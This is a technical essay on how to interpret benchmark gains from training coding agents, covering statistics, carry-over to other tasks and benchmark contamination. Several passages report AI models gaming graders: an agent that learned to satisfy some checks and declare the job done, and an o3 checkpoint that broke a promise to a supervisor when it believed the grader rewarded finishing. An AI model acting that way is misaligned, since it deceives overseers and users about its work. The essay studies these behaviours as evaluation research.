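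This is good evidence that the trained model solves more of these tasks than the original, but it does not show that the model improved on each benchmark, or by how much. The pooled gain is 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0, but 72% of the tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, which had the smallest gain. Weighting all five sets equally gives an average gain of 11.9 points. Both figures are correct, but a developer who chose between them after seeing the results could make the training look much better or worse.

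None of these calculations accounts for luck in training. The model came from a single training run, and a different random seed might have produced a better or worse one. When Zhang and colleagues trained with three seeds on the same tasks, one model scored well below the others on SWE-Bench Pro.

### Choices that move the numbers

The untrained model scores 31.0% on the DeepSWE leaderboard, but it solved 30 of 113 tasks, or 26.5%, in the researchers' own run. The gain from training is 12.4 points over the leaderboard score ($p = 0.055$) and about 17 points over the researchers' score ($p = 0.008$). A five-task difference between two runs of the same model is not unusual, but here the gain is significant at the 0.05 level only when measured against the lower score.

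Mehta and colleagues cautiously use the published score for their main result, which makes the gain look smaller. Their own run is in principle the fairer comparison because it used the same software and settings as the trained model's run. Running both versions several times on the same machines would have been better than relying on either score.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the researchers did not run the baseline themselves. They used a published score of 67.4% from Artificial Analysis, which averaged three runs in the same harness. A second outside tester got 67.0%, so the baseline score looks reliable. But Anthropic found that memory limits alone can move scores on a closely related version of this benchmark by 6 points. The two sets of machines may have differed, which could explain some of the 14.6-point gain. When the researchers left out both benchmarks with published baselines, the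 pooled $p$-value rose to 0.02.

On Terminal-Bench 3, eight of the trained model's 74 attempts failed because of problems with the harness. If those attempts are left out, the model solved 8 of 66, or 12.1%. Counting them as failures lowers its score to 8 of 74, or 10.8%, and reduces the gain from 10.7 points to 9.4. The gain is still significant at the usual threshold, though the $p$-value rises from 0.010 to 0.016. Rerunning the eight attempts would have removed the need to choose between these two scores.

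Surge AI sells training data, and the 1,700 tasks come from its own collections, so the company benefits if readers conclude that such tasks make models better. To its credit, the paper reports the counts, the intervals and the less flattering alternative explanations. A repeat by a team with no financial stake in the result, with several attempts per task and at least one more training run, would be more informative than any further analysis of these numbers.

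### What changed in the agent's behaviour

Mehta and colleagues also tried to find out what the model had learned. They began with the untrained model's 83 failures in their own DeepSWE run, and most of these came close to passing. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour, and 84% of the failures broke none of the existing behaviour.

They then read pairs of transcripts for tasks that the untrained model had failed and the trained one had solved. They describe four kinds of failure that the trained model avoided:

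- It lost fewer requirements. A task in FastAPI, a framework for web services, listed 20 requirements. The untrained model built nearly everything but defined two functions separately that should have been methods of an object. That one slip failed 16 of 137 tests.
- It tested what the task asked for, not what it had built. In another task, default values had to work in functions with and without names. The untrained model supported only functions without names, and all its own tests used that form.
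- It protected what had to stay. Asked to stop a website's layout from jumping while keeping all visible elements, the untrained model deleted two components. The trained model first noted what it was not allowed to change.
- It built better checks for itself. For a two-dimensional physics problem, the untrained model wrongly assumed that one dimension was enough, then tested its program on data that contained the same assumption. The trained model started from a known two-dimensional solution and worked backwards to an input, which exposed a fault before it submitted.

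The researchers conclude that the model learned how to finish work more than it learned new technical knowledge. They link each habit to the training tasks. For example, an attempt that broke existing behaviour earned no reward, which should teach a model to be careful not to break it.

This account is plausible and the examples are concrete, but the researchers chose only pairs in which the untrained model had failed and the trained model had succeeded, so the trained model was bound to look better. If they had run the untrained model twice, the second run would also have solved some tasks that the first did not, and a reader could find good habits in those transcripts too. A fairer test would include the tasks that only the untrained model solved, and readers would count each kind of mistake without knowing which model had made it.

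The link to the reward is also untested, because the researchers did not train a second model with a different reward. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewards on shorter programming problems and found no consistent advantage for partial credit over an all-or-nothing reward.

Step counts are better evidence that the model works differently, because they cover every task, solved or not. On DeepSWE, the median attempt took 150 steps before training and 98 after it. On Terminal-Bench 3, the median dropped from 102 steps to 78. The trained model solved more tasks while typically taking fewer steps, which rules out the explanation that training only taught it to keep going for longer.

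## How far training gains carry over to other tasks

Training on the 1,700 coding tasks improved Kimi K2.7 Code's scores on all six outside benchmarks, but some models trained to fix bugs have become worse at writing tests that reproduce bugs. To compare such results, a developer needs a way to measure how much of a gain carries over.

### Gaps and ratios

Let $G_{\text{in}}$ be the gain on the in-distribution holdout and $G_{\text{out}}$ the gain on a held-out benchmark, both in percentage points. The gap is $G_{\text{in}} - G_{\text{out}}$ and the carry-over ratio is $G_{\text{out}} / G_{\text{in}}$. When $G_{\text{in}}$ is positive, the ratio is 1 if the model gains equally on both and negative if it gets worse on the held-out benchmark.

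Surge AI initially reported that its office-task training raised scores by 17.3 points on the holdout and by smaller amounts on three outside benchmarks. These were Toolathlon, which tests long tasks that combine many tools; τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service; and BFCL-V4, which tests whether a model calls functions correctly.

| Benchmark | Gain in points | Gap to the holdout | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
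| Toolathlon | 9.6 | 7.7 | 0.55 |
| τ²-Bench | 5.3 | 12.0 | 0.31 |
| BFCL-V4 | 3.5 | 13.8 | 0.20 |

By this measure, a little over half of the gain carried over to Toolathlon and a fifth to BFCL-V4. Toolathlon is also the benchmark closest to the training tasks, because Mehta and colleagues modelled the collection on it and reused some of its tool definitions, though none of its tasks or graders.

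### Why the ratios can mislead

Mehta and colleagues later updated the holdout gain to 17.5 points and added two software benchmarks. The number of points a model can gain on a benchmark depends on how many tasks it failed before training, so the last column below gives the gain as a share of those tasks.

| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain in points | Ratio to holdout gain | Share of failures removed |
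|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 | – | 19% |
| Toolathlon | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 | 0.55 | 12% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 | 0.33 | 7% |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 | 0.30 | 12% |
| BFCL-V4 | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 | 0.16 | 5% |

Toolathlon's ratio is almost twice that of τ²-Bench, but training removed about 12% of the failures on each. SWE-Bench Pro ranks second by points gained and fourth by share of failures removed.

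Comparing benchmarks by the share of failures removed can also mislead, because the remaining failures may be harder to fix on some benchmarks than on others. Mehta and colleagues calculate that training on the 1,700 coding tasks removed 45% of the failures on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The same training removed under 8% on the much harder Terminal-Bench 4. Faulty graders distort the share too. Suppose a model rises from 78% to 82% on a benchmark where faulty graders limit the score to 84%. It has removed 18% of all its failures, but two-thirds of those that any model could remove.

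The ratio is also uncertain because the holdout gain is uncertain. Surge AI's holdout has only 40 tasks, and the model went from solving 4 of them to solving 11. If the two runs are treated as independent, that gain has a standard error of 8.5 points and a 95% interval from about 1 to 34 points. Even if the Toolathlon gain were exact, the true ratio could be as low as 0.28 or well above 1.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SETA*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on 560 command-line environments. Its average score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.1% to 10.7%, and its score on CompileBench, which tests whether an agent can build real software projects, rose from 6.7% to 40%. The roughly fourfold difference between these gains is a poor measure of how much more the training helped with compiling than with the command-line work it was meant to teach. CompileBench has only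 15 tasks, so the model went from solving one task to solving six, and its scores allowed four attempts per task while the Terminal-Bench scores allowed one. On QuixBugs, a set of 80 small repair problems, solving six more tasks raised the score by only 7.5 points.

It is therefore best to publish the scores before and after training, with the number of tasks, and to treat the ratio as a rough summary. Comparisons between training sets are easier to interpret when they use the same starting model and benchmarks, because the starting scores and maximum possible scores are then the same.

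### Better at fixing bugs, worse at writing tests

In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) tested models on two kinds of work besides bug fixing: writing a test that reproduces the bug described in an issue (SWT-Bench) and writing a whole library (Commit-0). The models all started from Qwen2.5-Coder and had been trained to imitate recorded attempts at SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym or SWE-smith tasks.

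The researchers also built a training collection, SWE-Playground, without using any existing repository. A language model proposes a project and divides it into tasks, and agents then write the tests and the code. The researchers collected 704 attempts from 28 such projects, including attempts to fix planted bugs, write tests that expose them and rebuild whole libraries.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HYBRID-GYM*, tested the same models alongside one trained on their own collection. The scores below are for the 32-billion-parameter versions.

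| Training set | Attempts imitated | Projects | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWT-Bench Lite (%) | Commit-0 Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.0 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 11 | 20.6 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | 10 | 34.4 | 3.3 | 11.6 |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | 128 | 40.2 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Playground | 704 | 28 | 31.2 | 18.1 | 14.0 |
| Hybrid-Gym | 4,470 | 762 | 32.4 | 17.0 | 13.5 |

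Training on SWE-Gym or R2E-Gym made the model much better at fixing bugs but cut its score on test writing by about two-thirds. The percentages are consistent with a set of 276 tasks, which would mean a drop from 26 solved tasks to 9. This drop is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two trained models also scored lower on SWT-Bench Verified, where the score fell from 9.0% to 2.8% and 4.4%.

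Zhu and colleagues conclude that training on these collections encourages overfitting to a narrow kind of task. A plausible explanation is that a model that has only imitated bug repairs starts repairing the code when the task is to write a test, but the scores alone can't confirm this. The damage was limited, since both models improved slightly on Commit-0. The SWE-smith model also trained only on bug fixing but improved on all three benchmarks, so training on a single kind of task does not always do harm.

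Tests on small models can miss this effect. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder solved only 0.7% of SWT-Bench Lite, or about two tasks, both before and after R2E-Gym training. Its score had almost no room to fall, so a developer who tested only this model would have missed the loss that appeared in the larger one.

SWE-Playground's high scores are weaker evidence of carry-over than they look, because its training data included all three kinds of task. Some smaller experiments are more informative. A 7B model trained only on the 280 attempts at general project work improved on all three benchmarks, for instance from 1.8% to 8.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Training only on the 213 bug-fixing attempts gave 11.0% on that benchmark, as did combining the two sets. Adding the 211 attempts at test writing and library building raised the score to 17.0%. Practice at writing tests and libraries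 seems to have helped with fixing bugs, although the full set was also the largest.

### Learning to search a repository

Hybrid-Gym goes further by leaving out the benchmark tasks altogether. Xie and colleagues first sorted the actions in successful attempts by purpose and found that around 70% went into reasoning, exploring the repository and editing code. An agent can practise all of these without a working installation of the project, which is usually the hardest part of a training environment to build. They designed four simple tasks:

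- The agent gets a description of a function, finds the function among thousands and adds a comment to it.
- It reads an issue, finds the code responsible and leaves a comment with a plan for the fix.
- It finds everything that a given function calls directly and comments on each item.
- It rewrites a function whose body the researchers have removed.

None of these tasks involves resolving an issue, writing a test suite or building a library. The 32B model still improved by 25.4 points at bug fixing, 7.9 at test writing (on SWT-Bench Verified) and 5.1 at library building. Adding Hybrid-Gym to SWE-Playground raised scores on all three, for example from 16.2% to 21.0% on SWT-Bench Verified.

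After training, the model edited the correct file in 75.4% of its SWE-bench attempts, up from 45.6%, and the share of attempts that got stuck repeating the same action fell from 29.4% to less than 2%. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning basic agent skills, such as finding the right file and avoiding loops. A model that already has these skills would have less to learn from the training tasks.

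The 7B model scored 12.8% on SWE-bench Verified after training on about 500 attempts at Hybrid-Gym's function-locating task, and 10.6% after training on about as many attempts at SWE-Gym's real bug fixes. But some of the Hybrid-Gym attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released long after SWE-Gym, so the higher score could be due to a stronger teacher model as much as to a better task.

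### What had to match

Xie and colleagues also changed one property of the training data at a time and measured the effect on 50 of the easier SWE-bench tasks.

Performance on SWE-bench depended heavily on the output format used in training. In one version of the function search, the agent wrote its plan in a message instead of adding it to the code. The search was the same, but the training attempts no longer contained file edits, and performance on SWE-bench fell sharply. Training had to include producing a patch, even one that only added a comment.

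Whether the training tasks required exploration also mattered. The researchers put short programming problems in a dummy repository so the agent would use the same harness and tools as in the other tasks. Training on these problems helped less than training the agent to document functions in real repositories. Documenting functions involves simpler code, but the agent has to find its way around a project.

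To test the role of reasoning, one study compared three training tasks of increasing difficulty: renaming a function at a known location, documenting a given function, and finding a function from its description. The harder the training task, the better the model did on SWE-bench. Training on the longest quarter of the recorded attempts also improved the model more than training on the shortest quarter.

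Training on successful attempts at the same tasks could help or hurt a model, depending on which model produced them. Imitating OpenAI's o3-mini made the trained model worse, because o3-mini often wrote its reasoning in one turn and acted in the next. The trained model learned to produce turns that contained only reasoning and stopped calling tools. Joining each piece of reasoning to the action that followed it solved the problem.

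The last experiment compared training sets drawn from different repositories, each with 500 attempts at the function search. Training on 500 different repositories worked better than training on seven. Training on the 12 repositories that SWE-bench itself uses brought no advantage, which is weak evidence that a training set can share a few projects with a benchmark without inflating scores. With 50 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is 7 points, so the experiment could have missed an advantage of several points. The agents also practised finding functions in those repositories, not fixing their bugs, and the base model may already have learned a lot about such popular projects. Developers should still remove shared repositories where they can.

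### From office work to software

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines the same Surge AI training run as the ratios above, but with a test less similar to the training tasks. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B first learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, then trained by reinforcement learning on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web research. None of the tasks was software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

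That is about 42 more solved tasks out of 731. Even if the two runs were independent, the standard error would be 2.2 points and $z$ would be 2.6, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. The researchers also list 77 tasks that only the trained model solved. If that count comes from the same runs, the trained model must have failed 35 tasks that the original model solved, and a paired comparison gives a $z$ of 4.0. But the count may come from different runs, because the list includes 12 newly solved holdout tasks and the trained model solved only 11 holdout tasks in the scored run.

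The 2.8-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is much less certain, since it amounts to only two or three tasks. *T1* (2026) trained the same starting model on command-line tasks and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by much more, from 43.8% to 64.0%. The benchmark versions and training recipes differ, but a gap this wide suggests that office tasks are a poor substitute for command-line training. Ritchie and colleagues did not train a second model on an equal amount of software work, so their study cannot show how close the office tasks came to the gain that software training would have produced on SWE-Bench Pro.

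Ritchie and colleagues argue that training on spreadsheets helped the model with code because it became better at keeping track of long jobs. They point to similar mistakes in both kinds of work. In a holdout task about planning a student's courses, every course had to be at second-year level. The untrained model noted the rule and ruled out STAT1010, but later chose it anyway while fixing an overloaded semester. In a SWE-Bench Pro task, a parser had to preserve line breaks. The untrained model got this right at first, then changed its correct code to satisfy an old test that required the opposite. The trained model avoided both mistakes.

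Like the transcript pairs in the Kimi study, these come only from tasks that the trained model alone solved. Counts over all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks are more representative:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that read files or search, per attempt | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Share of retrieved text already seen in the attempt | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Lines added by the final patch | 415.5 | 111.7 |
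| Attempts that ran a standard test program | 37.5% | 73.3% |

The trained model clearly worked differently, but some of its gains may come from learning to finish and submit something, which the reward encouraged. An office attempt that met fewer than half of its criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for making tool calls, using more than three different tools and ending normally. The untrained model often gathered the right evidence but never wrote the output file. On Toolathlon's office tasks, the untrained model solved nothing, while the trained model solved 16.5%. Mehta and colleagues did not train a version without this partial credit, so the size of its effect is unknown.

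### Better graders or more environments

Even if general working habits carry over, a developer might still expect to need training environments from every field the agent will work in. Yao and colleagues tested this with their River training recipe. They divided its filtered command-line tasks into eight domains, trained models on some or all of the domains, and tested every model on about 300 tasks set aside from the same collection.

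| Reinforcement learning on | Score on all eight domains (%) | Data tasks (%) | Numerical tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 32.3 | 29.2 | 45.5 |
| Two domains (debugging and systems) | 49.2 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| Four domains | 53.6 | 53.8 | 69.7 |
| All eight domains | 53.9 | 56.9 | 69.7 |

Training on only debugging and systems tasks produced nearly four-fifths of the gain from training on all eight domains. The two-domain model also improved on types of task it had never practised, by two-thirds as much as the eight-domain model on data tasks and half as much on numerical tasks. It had far fewer training environments, about 800, which could explain some of the shortfall. All the test tasks came from the training collection, so the experiment shows that gains carry over between subjects but doesn't test whether they carry over to new kinds of grader or task format.

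Yao and colleagues argue that the quality of the grader matters more than the number of environments for gains on outside benchmarks. They filtered TMax, a collection of about 15,000 environments, down to 3,500. They used a language model to look for faults such as weak tests or instructions that did not match the grader, then dropped tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice. Across models from 2 to 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on the filtered set produced gains that were on average 106% larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than training on the full collection. However, the size of this advantage is less certain than its direction, because the scores for the full collection came from an earlier report by another team, and Yao and colleagues ran their own training containers on different infrastructure.

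In one of their early runs, Qwen3-8B first imitated about 13,600 attempts from a narrow range of tasks, then trained in poor, unfiltered command-line environments that gave partial credit. Its reward and its score on held-out in-distribution tasks rose, but its scores on outside benchmarks fell. The agent had learned to satisfy some of the checks and then declare the job finished. The comparison of SWE-Gym tasks could only suggest this failure, because that study had no in-distribution holdout.

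The same environments and reward did no such harm when the model had first imitated a larger, more varied set of about 78,000 attempts. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model with the skills to solve a task is less likely to take shortcuts. In a separate experiment, they controlled for size by cutting the varied set to match the narrow one. The two models scored about the same after imitation, but the one trained on varied examples gained much more from reinforcement learning.

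Results for web agents also depend on the quality of the training environments. In Microsoft's *Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026), training in shallow environments lowered accuracy on live websites from 80% to 75%, while training in deeper environments for the same domains raised it to 85%. Repairing one faulty environment raised the score of the model trained on it from 16.2% to 38.5%.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether good habits improve scores. Agents that checked their work before finishing succeeded more often, so the researchers added a reward for checking. The agents checked more, but their scores did not improve. A penalty for repeating nearly identical steps did raise scores. The extra testing by Surge AI's office-trained model may likewise accompany its better results without causing them.

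### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that their results are hard to compare directly.

| Training | Method | Starting model | Training data | Result on other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym | imitation | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 491 and 3,321 attempts | −6.2 points on SWT-Bench Lite for both |
| Hybrid-Gym | imitation | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4,470 attempts | +7.6 points on SWT-Bench Lite |
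| Surge AI's office tasks | imitation, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 3,000 attempts, then 363 tasks | +5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro |
| River | imitation, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-8B | 78,000 attempts, then 3,500 environments | +13.7 points on average over four command-line benchmarks |
| SETA | reinforcement learning | Qwen3-8B | 560 environments | +9 points on translating C programs to Rust |

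Hybrid-Gym used only imitation and improved on every task tested, so broad gains do not require reinforcement learning, and imitation alone cannot explain why SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym made test writing worse. Studies that used both methods differ in which method contributed more. In *T1*, imitation added 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and reinforcement learning added another 14.6. In *ToolSpace* (2026), which trains agents to combine tools from several environments, imitation added 18.0 points and reinforcement learning added 2.2.

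The models with opposite results on test writing all started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so model size cannot explain the difference either. Size does affect whether a loss is visible, as the 7B results show. A model's starting skill also limits how much it can gain. Training on the SETA environments more than tripled Qwen3-8B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model, only from 40% to 43%.

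Some apparent carry-over may come from a weak model learning to answer in the expected format. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained two base models, which do not yet follow instructions reliably, on about 13,000 recorded bug fixes. Both improved in mathematics and science as well as code, with little change in factual recall. The 32B model rose from 61% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, while the 72B model rose only from 67% to 76%. The 72B model did better on SWE-bench Verified, so a difference in how the two models format their answers is a likelier explanation for its lower HumanEval score than weaker programming ability.

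The number of projects in a training collection fits the results better than the amount of data does. R2E-Gym supplied nearly five times as many attempts as SWE-Playground but made test writing worse. The two collections that did harm cover 10 and 11 projects, and the three that helped cover 28, 128 and 762. Xie and colleagues' experiment with seven and 500 repositories supports this explanation, but it measured only bug fixing, and five collections are too few to rule out a coincidence.

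The content of the recorded attempts is another likely reason the gains carry over. Zhu and colleagues told their agent to write its own checks before looking at the supplied tests, which is similar to the task in SWT-Bench. Their attempts were also about twice as long as those from SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, and 42% of their tool calls ran commands, compared with about 27% in the other two datasets. A model that imitates such attempts practices testing even when the task is to write a feature.

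A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. One teacher model would attempt SWE-Gym's bug fixes and Hybrid-Gym's search tasks in the same repositories, and the researchers would keep the same number of successful attempts from each. They would then train separate copies of the same model on each set, with several random seeds, and test them on bug fixing, test writing and library building. If training on bug fixes still made the model worse at writing tests, the cause would be the type of task. If the loss disappeared, the more likely causes would be the small number of projects or the way the earlier teachers worked.

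## What a gain or a gap on a held-out benchmark shows

Kimi K2.7 Code's gains on six outside benchmarks show that training changed something that matters beyond the training environment, but not what changed. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, to solve more reliably the ones it sometimes could, or only to submit its work properly. Its training tasks may have resembled the benchmarks. The model may also have become better at working out what a grader will accept. These explanations imply different behavior in use, and a developer can test most of them.

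### New skill or better use of old skill

Pass@k with a large $k$ can help distinguish new skill from greater reliability. Suppose training raises an agent's success rate on a task from one attempt in ten to five in ten. Given 100 attempts, the untrained agent would almost certainly solve the task at least once, so pass@100 would be nearly the same before and after training. If the task instead required a skill the agent learned only in training, the untrained agent would fail all 100 attempts.

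*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning for mathematics, programming and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did extend that range.

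The test is less reliable for coding agents. Yue and colleagues argue that guessing almost never produces a program that passes all its unit tests, but the tests in repository benchmarks often accept wrong patches. If a wrong patch passes on 1% of attempts, a model that can never solve the task still has a 63% chance of at least one pass in 100 attempts. Somebody therefore has to read the untrained model's rare passes before counting them as evidence of skill.

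The problems Yue and colleagues used also need no tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and trained it by reinforcement learning on 200 questions. They then tested the trained and untrained models, allowing 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 and the untrained one 77. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach agents something new.

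The evidence that reinforcement learning took the model beyond its starting point is thin. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would arise by luck about 22% of the time. A question that the untrained model answers correctly in 1% of attempts would have a 53% chance of looking unsolvable after 64 tries. The evidence that reinforcement learning did better than imitation is stronger. A copy trained to imitate worked solutions to the same 200 questions solved only 73. The reinforcement-learning model solved nine questions that this copy missed and missed one that the copy solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting point, so the dispute is still open.

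Somebody who wants one bug fixed in one attempt benefits whether training made the model able to solve new problems or only more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. The distinction matters for predicting the effect of more training. If a gain comes only from reliability, the single-attempt score should level off with more training of the same kind, near the score that the untrained model reaches with many attempts.

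### Handing in the work

An agent that does the work but never submits it scores zero, so training can raise a score by teaching the agent to submit. Yue and colleagues note that their untrained models often gave badly formatted or meaningless answers. Surge AI's office-trained model had earned partial reward for using tools and ending normally, so learning to finish properly may well explain some of its gain.

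To check how much of a gain came from submitting more often, the developer can count valid submissions. Suppose the untrained agent submits a patch in 70% of attempts and passes in 40%, while the trained agent submits in 95% and passes in 55%. Among submitted patches, the pass rates are 57% and 58%, so nearly all of the gain came from submitting more often. This is only a rough guide, because the attempts that ended without a patch may have been on harder tasks. A better check is a control run, in which the developer trains another copy of the model with a reward for any valid submission, right or wrong, and measures how much of the gain that copy achieves.

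For Kimi K2.7 Code on DeepSWE, this explanation looks weak. Before training, the median failed attempt already passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour, so most of those attempts had produced largely working code.

### Training tasks that resemble the benchmark

A company can write its own training tasks to resemble a popular benchmark without copying any of them. A resulting gain is real, but it is weak evidence of improvement on other kinds of work. If the benchmark was released after the training data, as were four of the six benchmarks used for Kimi K2.7 Code, the tasks can't have been written to imitate it. They may still resemble it, though, because a new version of Terminal-Bench is a lot like the old one.

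If resemblance to the training data explains the gain, the gain should be largest on the tasks most like that data. Reviewers who have not seen the results can rate how closely each benchmark task matches its nearest training task, and the developer can then compare the gains on the most and least similar halves. Checking that the model scored about the same on both halves before training helps rule out a difference in difficulty as the explanation. Retraining without the training tasks that match most closely is a more direct test, but it requires another training run.

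### Learning to satisfy graders

All the benchmarks used to test Kimi K2.7 Code have automatic graders, and so did its training environments. An agent that had learned to work out what graders reward would therefore have an advantage on all of these benchmarks.

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means taking actions that the designers did not intend but that earn a high reward, while reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A model can do one without the other. For instance, a reward-seeking model may notice that it could rig the unit tests, but write an honest solution because it concludes that a grader would probably catch the rigging. The developer wanted this behaviour, but it would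 change if the model expected nobody to check.

A second automatically graded benchmark can't rule out reward-seeking. One agent might fix a bug because the user asked for it, and another because it expects hidden tests. Where the tests reward what the user wants, both agents write the same patch and get the same score, so adding more benchmarks of this kind doesn't help. The agents behave differently where a grader is faulty, but there the reward-seeker gets the higher score.

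In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell such agents apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They generated thousands of articles, memos and transcripts describing a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same coding tasks. If each copy does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

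The researchers instilled the preferences rather than stating them in the prompt, because models sometimes recognise a stated preference as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. Most of the preferences were about trivial matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither option was correct.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew during the run, while the balance among users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. They also tested an early and a late checkpoint on a task where the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can then finish the job only by using it.

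| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. But this was one training run, and most of the tasks were short. The style experiments gave mixed results on a set of programming exercises that agents solve with tools, the evaluation closest to ordinary coding-agent work. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model can also mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs in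 a usable way.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training environments become more varied. In each environment, the model being trained can rely on know-how specific to that environment or reason about what the grader rewards. If reasoning about the grader gives some advantage on average, and practice at it carries over between environments at least as well as the specific know-how does, each added environment strengthens that reasoning further. With enough variety, it can take over even if it was rare at the start. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at the task by one route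 does not help the other.

The same reasoning applies to any habit that works everywhere, such as rereading the task description or testing a patch before submitting it. Varied training could therefore make a model a more careful programmer, better at satisfying graders, or some of both, and any of these would raise scores across a wide range of held-out benchmarks.

As a partial check, reviewers can compare patches written before and after training, without knowing which are which, against both the requirements that tests cover and those that appear only in the task description. If the trained agent meets more of the tested requirements but no more of the untested ones, it has probably learned to target the tests. Equal improvement on both is evidence against this but not conclusive, because an agent that is trying only to pass the tests still has reason to meet every requirement if it can't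 tell which ones are tested.

### When two benchmarks disagree

A low score on a second benchmark is not in itself a sign of overfitting. Suppose an agent scores 60% on one benchmark and 43% on another before training, and 70% and 45% after. The gap has grown from 17 points to 25, so only 8 points of it can be due to the training, and those 8 have several possible causes.

| Possible cause | What to do | What to expect if this is the cause |
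|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the first benchmark | write fresh tasks in the style of that benchmark and run both versions | the gain is much smaller on the fresh tasks |
| Harder tasks on the second | run unrelated models on both benchmarks | they score lower on the second too |
| Stricter grader on the second | have people review rejected patches from both by one standard | they accept more of the patches rejected on the second |
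| Unfamiliar harness on the second | rerun its tasks in the training harness | the trained version improves more than the untrained one |

Several of these causes can operate at once. Zhang and colleagues' models trained on the original SWE-Gym tasks improved on SWE-bench Verified but not on SWE-Bench Pro. The unfamiliar harness and languages may have contributed, but they can't fully explain the difference, because models trained on the audited tasks did improve on SWE-Bench Pro under the same conditions.

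### How a benchmark stops being held out

A benchmark can lose its independence even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a team trains two versions of a model on different data and keeps the one that scores higher on SWE-Bench Pro, then chooses between two reward rules, two mixes of programming languages and two release candidates in the same way. Each choice passes a little information about the benchmark's 731 tasks into the final model. If the team also reads the failed attempts and builds training tasks to fix the weaknesses, the benchmark has become a development set.

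Part of the effect is luck. If 100 equally good versions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the highest scorer will on average score 4.5 points too high. With 1,000 versions, the average excess rises only to 5.8 points. Rerunning the highest scorer removes the error from a lucky run, but not the error from an accidental fit to those particular tasks, and such fits can accumulate over many rounds of selection. Developers may also steer their research towards the kind of work the benchmark contains. This produces real skill, but the score then overstates the agent's ability at other kinds of work.

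*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes a cycle in which companies adopt a fixed benchmark, scores climb towards the ceiling, and a newer benchmark replaces it. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro lasted about five months.

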